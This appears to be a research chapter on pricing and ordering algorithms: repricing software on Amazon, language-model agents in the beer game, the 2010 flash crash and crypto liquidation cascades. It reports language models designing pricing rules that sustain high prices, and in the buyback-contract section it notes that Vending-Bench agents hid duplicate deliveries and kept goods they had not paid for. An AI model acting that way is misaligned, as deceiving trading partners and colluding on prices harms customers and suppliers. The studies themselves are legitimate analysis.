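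The data came from a company that reprices offers for such sellers. Amazon notifies the company within seconds when a rival's price changes, and the company's software responds with a rule that the seller has chosen in advance. Most of these rules are of two types:

- An undercutting rule charges slightly less than the cheapest rival, but never less than the seller's minimum.
- A resetting rule does the same until it would have to go below the minimum, and then jumps to the seller's maximum.

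Sellers that started using a repricer lowered their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. In Musolff's day-by-day estimates, the new user's price fell by about 7% on the first day, while the market price hardly moved. Two months later, the market price was about 9% lower. The software seems to have first cut the price just enough to win the Buy Box, and rivals then responded.

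Resetting rules had the opposite effect. Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted such a rule. A €100 price that went through both average changes would fall to €90.33 and then rise to €100.63. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of products, but it suggests that resets can undo most or all of what customers gained from undercutting.

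Rivals that use an undercutting rule automatically follow a reset. If one seller raises its price from €4 to €16, a rival set to charge a cent less than its cheapest competitor moves to €15.99. Sellers with daily price cycles almost always reset at night, when a high price loses few sales.

In Musolff's model, two undercutting rules drive the price down to cost, while an undercutting rule and a resetting rule produce a price cycle. If profit falls off equally on both sides of the monopoly price, the price averages exactly the monopoly price during the cycle's downward phase.

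Suppose costs are zero and customers buy 20 − *p* units at price *p*. The monopoly price is €10, which earns €100. The owner of the resetting rule does best with a maximum of €16 and a minimum of €4, each of which earns €64. The price averages €10 on the way down, and for about half of the descent customers pay more than a monopolist would charge. A higher minimum would require more frequent resets, each of which loses some sales, while a lower one would make the last steps earn less than returning to the maximum.

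Two resetting rules also end up at cost. An owner can make a resetting rule hold a fixed price just below the level at which the rival jumps back up, and so take all the customers. The rival then has to lower its own minimum, and this continues until prices reach cost. An undercutting rule cannot hold a price like this because it automatically follows its rival back up. Prices stay high partly because one seller's software is too simple to break the cycle. None of this requires an agreement, whereas some American poster sellers did agree to fix prices and programmed their repricers to carry out the agreement.

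The price cycles can be tiny. In one example, Amazon and an outside seller offered the same running shoe, and the price moved up and down by ten cents about every 100 minutes. The swings hardly mattered to customers, but the outside seller's margin was about 35%, which is surprisingly high when two sellers compete to sell an identical shoe.

Cycling was still rare. Musolff counted only runs of at least four cycles, each with at least seven steps, and found at least one offer cycling a little over 2% of the time. This strict definition misses some real cycles. Cycles may also be hard to sustain with many sellers. In the model, once two sellers start undercutting, their rules keep reacting to each other's low prices and do not follow when a third seller raises its price.

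Bramante ran a field experiment with a custom-built repricer and found that commercial repricers were often less sophisticated than expected. Even simple repricers could behave collusively under some market conditions.

### Faster sellers and slower ones

Brown and MacKay argue that a seller that reacts faster than its rivals can raise everyone's prices without resets, punishments or an agreement. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing, and each sells

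units = 21 − own price + ½ × rival's price

If both shops charge €14, each sells 14 units and earns €196. Neither can earn more by changing only its own price. For example, a shop that raised its price to €15 would sell 13 units and earn €195.

Now suppose Shop A reprices once a week, while Shop B's software reprices every hour and always picks the price that earns the most that hour. If A raises its price to €15, B's software goes up to €14.25. A then sells slightly more than 13 units and earns about €197, so the increase is profitable. B earns about €203. Customers pay more at both shops, even though B's software only maximises B's earnings each hour and A only has to foresee how it will respond.

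Brown and MacKay collected 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019 to see whether real retailers reprice at different speeds. Two retailers could change prices within the hour. One repriced once a day, early in the morning, and two repriced once a week, just after midnight on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the fastest retailer made 13% more changes than usual to its price for the same product over the next three days, and the second fastest made 34% more.

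Faster retailers also charged less, as the theory predicts. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. Using a model fitted to these data, Brown and MacKay estimate that average prices were 5.2% higher and profits 9.6% higher than if all five retailers had set prices at the same moments.

The evidence that fast retailers react to slow ones is strong. The 5.2% figure is less certain, because the model assumes that slow retailers foresee those reactions, and nobody can observe what prices would otherwise have been. The price gaps may also have other causes. Some customers may pay more at a chain they know, and a retailer that competes on price has more reason to buy fast software.

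Musolff's finding that prices fell when sellers adopted repricers is consistent with this argument because it comes from a different setting. In the Buy Box, a difference of one cent can decide most of the sales, and a small seller may not know that it is competing with software. The large retailers in Brown and MacKay's data, by contrast, can keep customers at a higher price and have had years to learn how their rivals react. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) describes the features behind the effect as standard in software already widely used, including at Amazon and Walmart.com.

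### People and language models design the rules

Outsiders usually cannot see a company's complete pricing rule. For *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) therefore had 966 people design rules on a screen modelled on commercial repricers. Each person chose a starting price, how to respond to winning or losing the Buy Box, and what to do when a rule reached the highest or lowest allowed price. These choices allow 67,068 different rules.

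Two rules then competed in a game of 50 periods. In each period, one customer bought from the cheaper seller at a price between 2 and 10, and costs were zero. The designers played five games and could revise their rules between games but not during one. A rule could not refer to the last period, so the sellers could not plan a final price cut as the agents in Vending-Bench Arena could.

Hillenbrand and colleagues gave each group a different kind of help, such as a warning about price wars or ready-made rules. They also had three openly available language models design rules without people. Two of the models were tested both with and without lengthy reasoning before answering, making five versions in all. The table gives average prices and the profit gains they imply. The competitive price is 2 and the monopoly price is 10.

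| Who designed the rules | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 3.43 | 0.18 |
| People with a neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 0.19 |
| People warned about price wars | 4.13 | 0.27 |
| The same, with a chatbot that favoured high profits | 4.15 | 0.27 |
| People warned, with three ready-made rules to choose from | 4.26 | 0.28 |
| People warned, with one recommended rule | 5.28 | 0.41 |
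| Language models, all pairings of the five versions | 3.55 | 0.19 |
| Language models, both reasoning at length | 5.20 | 0.40 |

The recommended rule was tit-for-tat with a starting price of 10. A seller using it matches its rival's price after losing the Buy Box. The rule responds to price cuts much like the strategies that Q-learning sellers learned, but a person could select it with one click. About 40% of the rules in the group given this recommendation were of this type, compared with 8% among people without help, who undercut more often.

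The recommendation also raised prices when only one of the two sellers had received it. When the researchers matched first-game rules from this group with rules from people who had received no help, prices were 0.63 higher than when two unaided people competed, about a third of the full effect. A repricing company could therefore raise prices somewhat even if only some of the sellers in a market used its software.

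The chatbot's lack of effect is weak evidence about today's models, because it ran on Llama 3.3, released in 2024. The rules Llama 3.3 designed led to lower prices than the rules people designed without help. Reasoning models mostly chose tit-for-tat with high starting prices. When GLM-5, a Chinese model released in February 2026, reasoned at length and competed with a copy of itself, prices were higher than in any other group. However, that group's figure in the table, 5.20, comes from only 15 pairs, and models that reasoned did not keep prices high against every kind of rival.

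### How one rule can have different results

The book spiral and Kephart's price wars were unstable, since prices kept moving while costs and demand stayed the same. Brown and MacKay's retailers and the sellers using the recommended rule had high prices without much instability. Musolff's cycles had both high prices and instability, because the price kept moving around a high average.

An undercutting rule can contribute to either collusion or instability, depending on what the rival does. For example, a depot's software might always charge one cent less than its rival, but never less than cost.

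| Rival's rule | Result | Unstable | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also undercuts by a cent | Falls to cost and stays there | Only during the fall | Not for long |
| Undercuts, then resets | Cycles around the monopoly price | Yes | Yes |
| Charges 27% more than the depot | Rises without limit | Yes | Yes, until customers stop buying |
| The same, with a maximum price | Rises to about the maximum and stays there | Only during the rise | If the maximum is high |
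| Charges a fixed price | Stays one cent below it | No | If the fixed price is high |

The rule sets only the gap between the depot's price and its rival's. The price level depends on something else, such as the rival's rule, a maximum or the starting price. This is why the starting price mattered so much in the 2026 experiment. If two tit-for-tat rules start at the same price, they stay there, whether it is 10 or 3. An owner who tests a repricer against today's prices will therefore not learn what it does when a rival depot installs one too.

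## AI agents ordering stock along a supply chain

Orders can swing for much the same reason as prices in online shops, because each firm reacts to another's last move. A shop that sells slightly more than usual orders a little extra. Its supplier mistakes the larger order for a bigger rise in demand and orders even more, and the factory at the end of the chain may receive an order far above what customers are buying. This is called the bullwhip effect. Researchers have mostly used a simulation called the beer game to test whether AI agents would prevent it. The agents often had lower average costs than teams of students, but their orders still swung, and runs with the same setup could end very differently.

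### How one extra case becomes sixteen

In the beer game, which management schools have used since the 1960s, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player ships what it can to the stage below and decides how much beer to order from the stage above (the factory decides how much to brew). Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the delivery takes two more. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes but cannot deliver costs $1.

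Suppose customers have been buying 20 cases a week and then buy 21 a week from week 1 on. Each player expects next week's orders to equal this week's. It wants one week's expected sales in stock or on order, after subtracting anything it still owes. It therefore replaces what it has just sold and adjusts its stock by the change in sales:

order = latest order received + (latest order received − previous order received)

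| Week | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 21 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| 4 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 16 | 36 |
| 5 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 22 | 4 |
| 6 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 28 |
| 7 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 20 |

Customers buy 5% more, and three weeks later the factory brews 80% more than usual, then almost nothing the week after. Slow deliveries make this worse, because each player then needs more stock to cover the wait. If all four wanted to hold two weeks' sales in stock instead of one, the factory would first respond by brewing 101 cases instead of 36.

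A calmer forecast helps. Let θ be the number of weeks' sales that each player wants to cover, and let λ be how far it moves its forecast towards the latest order, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). If demand varies at random from week to week, Long and colleagues prove that the variance of orders *k* stages up the chain is at least Γ^*k* times the variance of demand, where

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

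The players in the table have θ = 1 and λ = 1, so Γ is 5 and the variance at the factory is at least 625 times that of customer demand. With λ = 0.2, Γ is about 1.44, and the lower bound falls to about 4.4 times. (The proof allows negative orders, which a real supplier would not accept.)

### Causes that need selfish players and causes that don't

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analysed four sources of the bullwhip effect in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. The table above shows one of them, forecast updating, in which each firm treats the orders it receives as information about demand. Nobody in the example is selfish, and four players who wanted only the lowest total cost would order the same way if they saw only orders, though they would have every reason to share the sales figures.

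Order batching can also happen without selfishness. If a shop sells 10 cases a week and a full truck carries 40, the cheapest plan may be to order 40 cases every fourth week. Cooperative shops would still want full trucks, though they could take turns so that their orders don't all arrive in the same week.

Price changes mostly cause problems when the buyer and supplier have separate owners. A buyer stocks up when its supplier offers a discount, or when prices are near the bottom of a cycle, and then orders nothing for a while. If both firms had the same owner, the discount would only move that owner's money from one firm to the other, so stocking up would make sense only if the beer was cheaper to make that week.

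The last source, inflated orders during a shortage, is the one that most clearly depends on self-interest. Suppose a factory has 60 cases of beer, two wholesalers need 40 each, and the factory divides the beer in proportion to their orders. If both order 40, each gets 30. If one orders 80 instead, it gets all 40 cases it needs and leaves 20 for the other. If both order 80, each gets 30 again, and the factory receives orders for 160 cases when the wholesalers need only 80.

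The usual beer game can't test rationing between rivals, because each stage has only one buyer. Prices are also fixed, and placing an order costs nothing. Human players still produce large swings, although they are supposed to keep the whole chain's cost down, so a bullwhip effect evidently doesn't require selfishness. According to Long and colleagues, Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that the swings persist even after researchers remove the conventional operational causes, partly because people pay too little attention to beer they have ordered but not yet received.

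### Language models against student teams

*A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017) applied deep Q-learning to the game years before language models could play it. Language models can play without such training, and the first claims about them were bold. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025) that systems using models such as GPT-5 and Llama 4 "overcame the bullwhip effect". The same researchers were much more cautious in their 2026 study.

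In the 2026 study, a separate copy of a language model runs each stage of the supply chain. Each agent's prompt lists its stock, unfilled orders and the latest order from the stage below. The agent is told to minimise "your total supply chain costs", which could mean its own costs or the whole chain's. The table gives average costs in dollars. In the runs with help, a central program told every agent what customers had bought that week, and a budget limited each agent's spending.

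| Model | 20 weeks, no help | 20 weeks, with help | 25 weeks, no help | Worst of 30 runs, 25 weeks, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,596 | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,063 | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen | 728 | 652 | 1,585 | 2,847 |

Eleven teams of Georgia Tech students averaged $3,207 over 20 weeks. The best result for the agents, $652, is the source of the claim that AI can cut costs by up to 80%. (The text of the study calls this model Qwen-3 4B, while one of its tables lists Qwen2.5 3B.)

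That average makes the agents look better than they were, because a few student teams did very badly. The median team of the eleven spent $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick spent without help. The best team spent $696, slightly less than Qwen's unaided average. The researchers excluded a twelfth team as an anomaly because it had run up costs of $208,920. The better agents' main strength was avoiding disasters of this kind, which is valuable to a firm but doesn't mean they played better than a competent person would.

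Older models did sometimes perform very badly. GPT-4o mini ran up about twice the costs of the average student team. A newer, much larger model may also do badly. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, from the company happily.ai, reports a 32-week game in which Claude Opus 4.8 ran up 2.6 times the costs of human teams, and the factory's largest order was ten times real demand. A single run reported by a vendor is weak evidence, especially in a game where results vary so much.

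### Same demand, different orders

The main finding of the 2026 study is how much the agents' results vary between runs. Over 30 runs with identical customers, prompts and rules, the standard deviation of total cost was 45% of the average for GPT-5 mini, 52% for Llama 4 Maverick and 26% for Qwen. The retailer's orders differed little from run to run, but the differences were larger further up the chain and grew over time at each stage. Long and colleagues call this pattern the "agent bullwhip".

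It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same situation can lead to different orders, and the agent at the next stage can't distinguish a random change in an order from a real change in demand. In the example with 20 cases a week, suppose the retailer's agent orders 21 by chance. The wholesaler then orders 22, the distributor orders 24, and the factory brews 28.

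The spread between runs stayed about as large even when the researchers asked the model for each order 10 times, and then 100 times, and used the most common answer. They conclude that the model lacks a stable way of managing stock, and that asking it more often only repeats the same faults.

A spending limit worked better. With Qwen over 25 weeks, it cut the average cost by 22%, the worst result by 45% and the relative spread from 26% to 12%. But the limit was twice total customer demand, and a real firm doesn't know next month's demand when it sets a budget. A limit that is too tight would stop an agent from responding to a real surge.

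Training worked best. The researchers had Qwen play batches of simulated games and reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than the corresponding decisions in other games of the same batch. The average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, the highest cost fell from $2,847 to $1,353, and the relative spread fell to 13%.

### What happens when each agent minimises its own cost

The gain from training disappeared when each stage trained a separate model on its own costs, as independent firms might. These agents did worse than the untrained model. The successful training also scored each agent on its own costs, which Long and colleagues found worked better than scoring by the whole chain's cost. But it trained one shared model on the experience of all four stages, so each stage dealt with partners that had learned the same way of ordering. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of learning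 together more than that of a shared goal.

Sharing one model doesn't always stabilize a supply chain. In *Collaborating in a competitive world* (2025), which tested reinforcement-learning agents that also set prices, agents with separate policies dampened the bullwhip effect. Agents that shared a policy bought far more stock and could charge significantly higher prices, a result that might please the chain's owner but is bad for its customers.

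Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, told every agent to minimise only its own cost. Customer demand varied at random between 0 and 8 cases, with odds that never changed, so there was no trend to forecast. The variance of orders still rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. Each set-up ran 32 times for 20 periods. In some runs, agents could see the stock and unfilled orders of the other stages. The table shows the median variance of orders, with two earlier studies of human players for comparison.

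| Players | Own data only | Shared stock data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, first study | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, second study | 30.9 | 19.8 |

Switching to a reasoning model, with no extra data, cut the variance by 34% for DeepSeek and 40% for GPT. Sharing data cut it by 41% for DeepSeek-V3 but only 10% to 23% for the other three models. In most cases, better reasoning reduced the variance at least as much as sharing data did, and neither required the agents to have a common goal. Since demand had no trend, the reasoning models probably did better by overreacting less, not by forecasting demand more accurately.

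Results also varied widely around the medians here. Without shared data, the standard deviation was larger than the average in all four groups of agents. A few extreme cases pushed the human averages into the thousands, so on this measure too, the agents' advantage was largest in the worst games.

Whether more data helps agents depends on the data and the model. Long and colleagues found that telling agents what customers had just bought lowered costs for every model, by 7% to 38%. A five-week history with an analysis of its ups and downs helped GPT-4o mini more, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the latest figure alone. Stock data, which reduced the swings in Jiang and colleagues' study, helped little in Long and colleagues' tests and often made the swings larger. When GPT-5 mini already had a budget cap, adding the customer data lowered its cost by less than 1%.

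An owner's instructions can also undo these gains. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* that orders swung most when agents put safe stock levels first, and least when they weighed the cost of holding stock against the cost of running out. An agent told never to let its depot run out, an instruction close to maximising uptime, would probably make orders less stable for the rest of the chain.

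Cooperative designs can also fail. *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025) simulated a chain of three firms facing disruptions such as a supplier failure. A selfish agent at the manufacturer did hardly better than a fixed ordering rule, and an early version with collaborating agents did worse than the rule because the agents hoarded stock. Pushing goods on towards the retailer solved the problem. The comparison is weak, though, because the fixed rule met only about 11% of customer demand in most scenarios, and Dhar scripted some of the steps that an AI agent would normally take.

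The experiments don't show that autonomous agents stabilise supply chains just by replacing people. Good models with a spending cap or joint training had fewer disasters than students did. But Jiang and colleagues found a statistically significant bullwhip effect with the language models and two kinds of trained agents they tested, and none with a simple formula that follows recent demand. A firm that wants steady orders may therefore not need an AI agent.

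### A contract that makes selfish choices fit together

Economists point out that self-interested owners don't need a shared goal if a contract makes the choice that is best for each of them also best for the chain. A buyback contract does this for decisions about how much to stock.

Suppose a factory brews beer for €2 a case and sells it to a shop for €6. The shop charges €10. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cases, and unsold beer is worthless. The shop gains from ordering another case as long as €10 times the chance of selling it is more than €6. That chance falls to 60% at 40 cases, so the shop orders 40. A case costs the two firms together only €2, so they would earn the most if the shop ordered 80, where the chance of selling one more is 20%.

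Now the factory raises its price to €7 but pays back €6.25 for every unsold case. The shop gains €3 on a case it sells and loses €0.75 on one it doesn't. At 80 cases, the expected gain from one more is 0.2 × €3 = €0.60 and the expected loss is 0.8 × €0.75 = €0.60, so the shop orders 80 cases.

| Terms | Order | Shop's average profit | Factory's average profit | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €6, no returns | 40 | €80 | €160 | €240 |
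| €7, with €6.25 back for unsold cases | 80 | €120 | €200 | €320 |

Both firms earn more under this contract, so two agents that each considered only their own profit could sign it and follow it.

To refund unsold beer, the factory has to know how many cases are really left over. Some agents in Vending-Bench hid duplicate deliveries or kept goods they had not paid for, and an agent like that might claim refunds for beer it had sold. The contract also settles how much to stock for one season, whereas the bullwhip effect involves orders that swing from week to week. Other terms could address some of the effect's selfish causes. For example, if the factory rationed beer by last year's sales instead of current orders, wholesalers would gain nothing by asking for 80 cases when they need 40. But these terms only change incentives, so an agent that forgets the beer already on its way will order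 too much under any contract.

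## Automated trading and the flash crash of May 2010

In the beer game, a supplier that overreacts to an order passes a larger one up the chain. Similar amplification occurred on 6 May 2010, when a selling program on an American futures market sold faster as trading volume rose, and its own sales helped raise that volume. The Dow Jones share index soon fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, then recovered almost as fast. The crash is unusually well documented because researchers could later see every completed trade in the futures market and which account made it. Most of the automated traders seem to have acted sensibly for their owners, but their combined actions left almost nobody willing to buy.

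### Thirty-six minutes

The US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructed the day in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started using an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and was then worth roughly $50,000. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

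At first there were enough buyers. Some were fast traders who planned to resell within seconds or minutes. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the fall.

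Many shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), by CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, records a sale of shares in the consulting firm Accenture at one cent.

### How selling speeds up selling

Tying the pace of sales to trading volume is normally cautious, because the program sells more slowly in a quiet market, where a large sale would move the price, and faster in a busy one. The table applies the 9% rule to the trading volumes that CME Group published.

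| Eastern time | E-minis traded | 9% of volume, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 | 1,330 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 | 2,911 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 | 4,458 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 | 4,970 |
| 2:50–2:55 | 205,188 | 3,693 |
| 2:55–3:00 | 112,800 | 2,030 |

The whole order would have taken almost an hour at the first rate and a quarter of an hour at the fastest.

The rule treats volume as a sign that the market can absorb more, but volume only counts how often contracts change hands. If the program sells a contract to a fast trader, who sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, one sale has produced three trades. Let *B* be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, and let *k* be the number of trades that each contract it sells leads to within the minute, including the first. Then

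next minute's sales = 0.09 × (*B* + *k* × this minute's sales)

With *B* at 10,000, the program starts by selling 900 contracts a minute. If *k* is 2, its sales level off at about 1,100 a minute, and if *k* is 6, at nearly 2,000. If *k* exceeds 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11, sales keep growing until the order runs out. At *k* = 12, the program sells 5,280 contracts in the fifth minute. The two Amazon sellers whose rules drove up the price of a book had the same problem, since each round of repricing multiplied the previous price.

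The true value of *k* is unknown, and other people had their own reasons to trade more as prices fell, so the table reflects more than this feedback. But contracts did circulate quickly. The CFTC and SEC describe fast traders passing the same positions back and forth. Figures in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, imply that the 16 most active of these accounts traded well over a million contracts that day. Together, they never held more than about 4,000 at once.

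### Where the buyers went

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they had traded on the previous three days. About 200 bought and resold all day while holding very little. The researchers called the 16 busiest "High Frequency Traders" and the others "Market Makers". None of these traders had a duty to keep buying.

A trader of this kind limits its holdings because the price may fall before it can resell them. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts. During the fall, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, about as many as the program alone had sold. Arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the excess. It was prudent for each intermediary to stop at its usual limit, but when they all reached their limits within the same few minutes, the price had to fall far enough to attract other buyers.

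The slower group's trading pattern changed during the crash, and some of its members did not trade at all that day. The fast group's pattern did not detectably change while prices fell. These traders were good at trading just before the price moved. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of all purchases at the asking price, but 58% of the last 100 before that price went up. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. The sale was tiny compared with that day's trading, but it was nearly twice the number of buy orders left at 2:45:28.

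### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko and colleagues became more guarded over the years about the fast traders' part in the crash. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In 2014, they wrote that fast traders had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. In the final version, they report that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change during the crash, and they draw no causal conclusion. The findings are compatible, because a habit of selling at the first sign of a fall does little harm when there are thousands of buy orders but a lot when there are few.

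CME Group published its account four days after the crash. It found no sign that fast traders had caused the fall and suggested that the stock exchanges' conflicting rules were to blame. The company was defending its own market, and its account doesn't mention the 75,000-contract order. Its explanation fits the shares that traded at one cent better than it fits the fall in the E-mini, which came first.

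The data firm Nanex objected that the fund's program never sold at the prices buyers were offering, but waited for buyers to accept its asking prices. If so, it could hardly have pushed the price down. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen which found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available.

In 2015, American authorities charged another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. He had made sellers look more numerous than they were by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His orders may well have discouraged buyers on 6 May, but he used the method on many other days without a crash, so they are unlikely to have caused the crash on their own. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected these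 orders, because their data contain only orders that led to a trade.

The recovery suggests that the big sell order was not sufficient to cause the crash either. If the program kept to its rule, it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in roughly the ten minutes after the pause, faster than before, but by then buyers had returned and the price was rising.

### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker pauses trading after a large price movement. The one that acted on 6 May was designed for stop orders, which tell the exchange to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. If a chain of these sales would have moved the E-mini's price more than six points, the circuit breaker paused the market. During the pause, traders could enter or cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set the price at which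 trading resumed. This gave buyers time to assess the market and place orders before the price moved again.

A price band rejects single orders that are too far from the last price. For the E-mini, the exchange refused any sell order more than 12 points below the last price. This catches typing errors, but it doesn't stop a slide, because the band moves down with the price. There were also market-wide limits, but they applied only after falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, so a fall of 9% did not trigger them.

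The E-mini reached its low in the same second that the pause began. This is encouraging evidence for circuit breakers, though one event cannot show what would have happened without the pause. Trading in Accenture's shares illustrates the risk of slowing trading on only some exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the shares at 2:46:10, but orders moved to exchanges that had not, and the one-cent sale came less than two minutes later. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the market price.

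### Bidders that failed together

Buyers in the 2010 crash mostly chose to stop buying, but in March 2020 some automated bidders on MakerDAO, a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain, were unable to buy. MakerDAO's borrowers deposit ether, the blockchain's own currency, and receive Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. If the ether loses too much value, software auctions it, and bots known as keepers bid for it in Dai.

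On 12 March, ether lost more than 40% of its value. So many people tried to trade that the network clogged and transaction fees soared. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts 4,447 auctions and only about four active keepers. One keeper had technical trouble for hours, and another ran out of Dai and took hours to find more. The other two bid almost nothing and often won. ForkLog cites a count of 1,462 auctions won with bids near zero, about a third of the total, and Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* puts the value of the ether sold this way at over $8 million. The system ended up about 5.4 million Dai short.

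Four keepers might look like a comfortable reserve. If each had an uptime of 95% and they failed independently, all four would be down at once about six times in a million. But if a clogged network disables every keeper 1% of the time, that joint failure is 1,600 times as likely, and adding a fifth keeper on the same network barely helps. (These percentages are invented.)

The two low bidders were also serving their owners' interests, since a bidder without competition has no reason to offer more. MakerDAO says there is not enough evidence to confirm or rule out a coordinated attack. The Dai shortage was also self-reinforcing. Keepers needed Dai to bid and borrowers needed it to repay their loans, so its price rose as high as $1.126. *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019, later updated) suggests that the near-zero sales may have made this spiral worse.

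MakerDAO later changed the auctions. In the new design, which *StableSims* (2022) describes, an outside price feed sets the opening price, and an auction must restart if the price drops too far, much like a price band. Keepers can also borrow the purchase money for the duration of the trade, so they no longer need a stock of Dai. But the protection depends on the price feed, and congestion also delayed the feeds in March 2020.

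### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

A larger cascade happened on 10 October 2025 in perpetual futures, contracts that let traders bet on a cryptocurrency's price mostly with borrowed money. A trader who puts $1,000 of their own into a $10,000 position loses all $1,000 if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange automatically sells the position before that happens.

These forced sales resemble the stop orders of 2010. Suppose an exchange will sell one trader's position when the price falls to 95, a second trader's at 92 and a third's at 89. News pushes the price from 100 to 95. If there are so few buyers that each forced sale lowers the price by 3, the first sale triggers the second, the second triggers the third, and the price ends at 86. If each sale lowers the price by only 1, the first sale takes it to 94 and triggers no others.

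FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that orders near the market price of bitcoin shrank by more than 90% on major exchanges, and that frozen trading screens kept some traders from managing their risk. The mechanism was therefore partly the same as in both earlier cases, with intermediaries pulling back and other traders cut off. However, the automatic sales were triggered by price rather than volume.

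Some exchanges then added autodeleveraging, a step that the E-mini market did not have. When a losing trader's money does not cover the loss, the exchange closes the positions of winning traders. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) calls this a last resort. According to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026), autodeleveraging on the exchange Hyperliquid took $704.6 million from winning traders to cover a shortfall of $304.5 million. It keeps the exchange solvent, but a market maker that loses one side of a balanced position this way has a good reason to stop buying.

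Even the size of the October event is uncertain. Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* counts $9.89 billion of forced sales in 14 hours, 70% of them within 40 minutes, while the usual figure is about $19 billion. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, from the law-firm publication SKrypto, describes the main cause as disputed. Researchers also lack the records they had for 2010. According to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), the exchange Binance no longer publishes its individual liquidations, so outsiders can observe only their effects. Wright argues in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age* that the market mostly held up, though she works for a company that operates trading venues.

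### What carries over to freight and retail

The volume feedback should be much weaker in freight. A pallet cannot change hands ten times in a minute, so *k* stays close to 1, and a program that booked 9% of a district's storage would speed up by only about a tenth. That would change if agents could resell bookings, because a reserved space on a truck could then pass through a dozen accounts before the truck left the yard. A program that counted those resales as demand would repeat the fund's mistake.

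Joint failure carries over more directly. A hundred depots may have separate owners and still depend on one mobile network, one payment service or one company's language model. Their average uptime is a poor guide to how many would fail at once if that service stopped. Depots that all close at the same time because power is expensive are more like the traders of 2010, because each follows its own limit.

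Price bands suit online shops, where they are easy to build into repricing software, but they need a fixed reference, such as the seller's cost. A band around that cost would have capped the price of the book that was listed at $23.7 million, whereas a rule limiting rises to 10% a day would still have let the price double in eight days.

Trading pauses are harder to apply to freight markets. A five-second pause was enough for the E-mini because new buyers only had to send an order. In freight, a replacement truck may be four hours away, and a load of frozen fish keeps thawing while the market is closed. A freight exchange could sensibly stop new bids for an hour, but it would have to keep accepted loads moving and require depots to give notice before they close.

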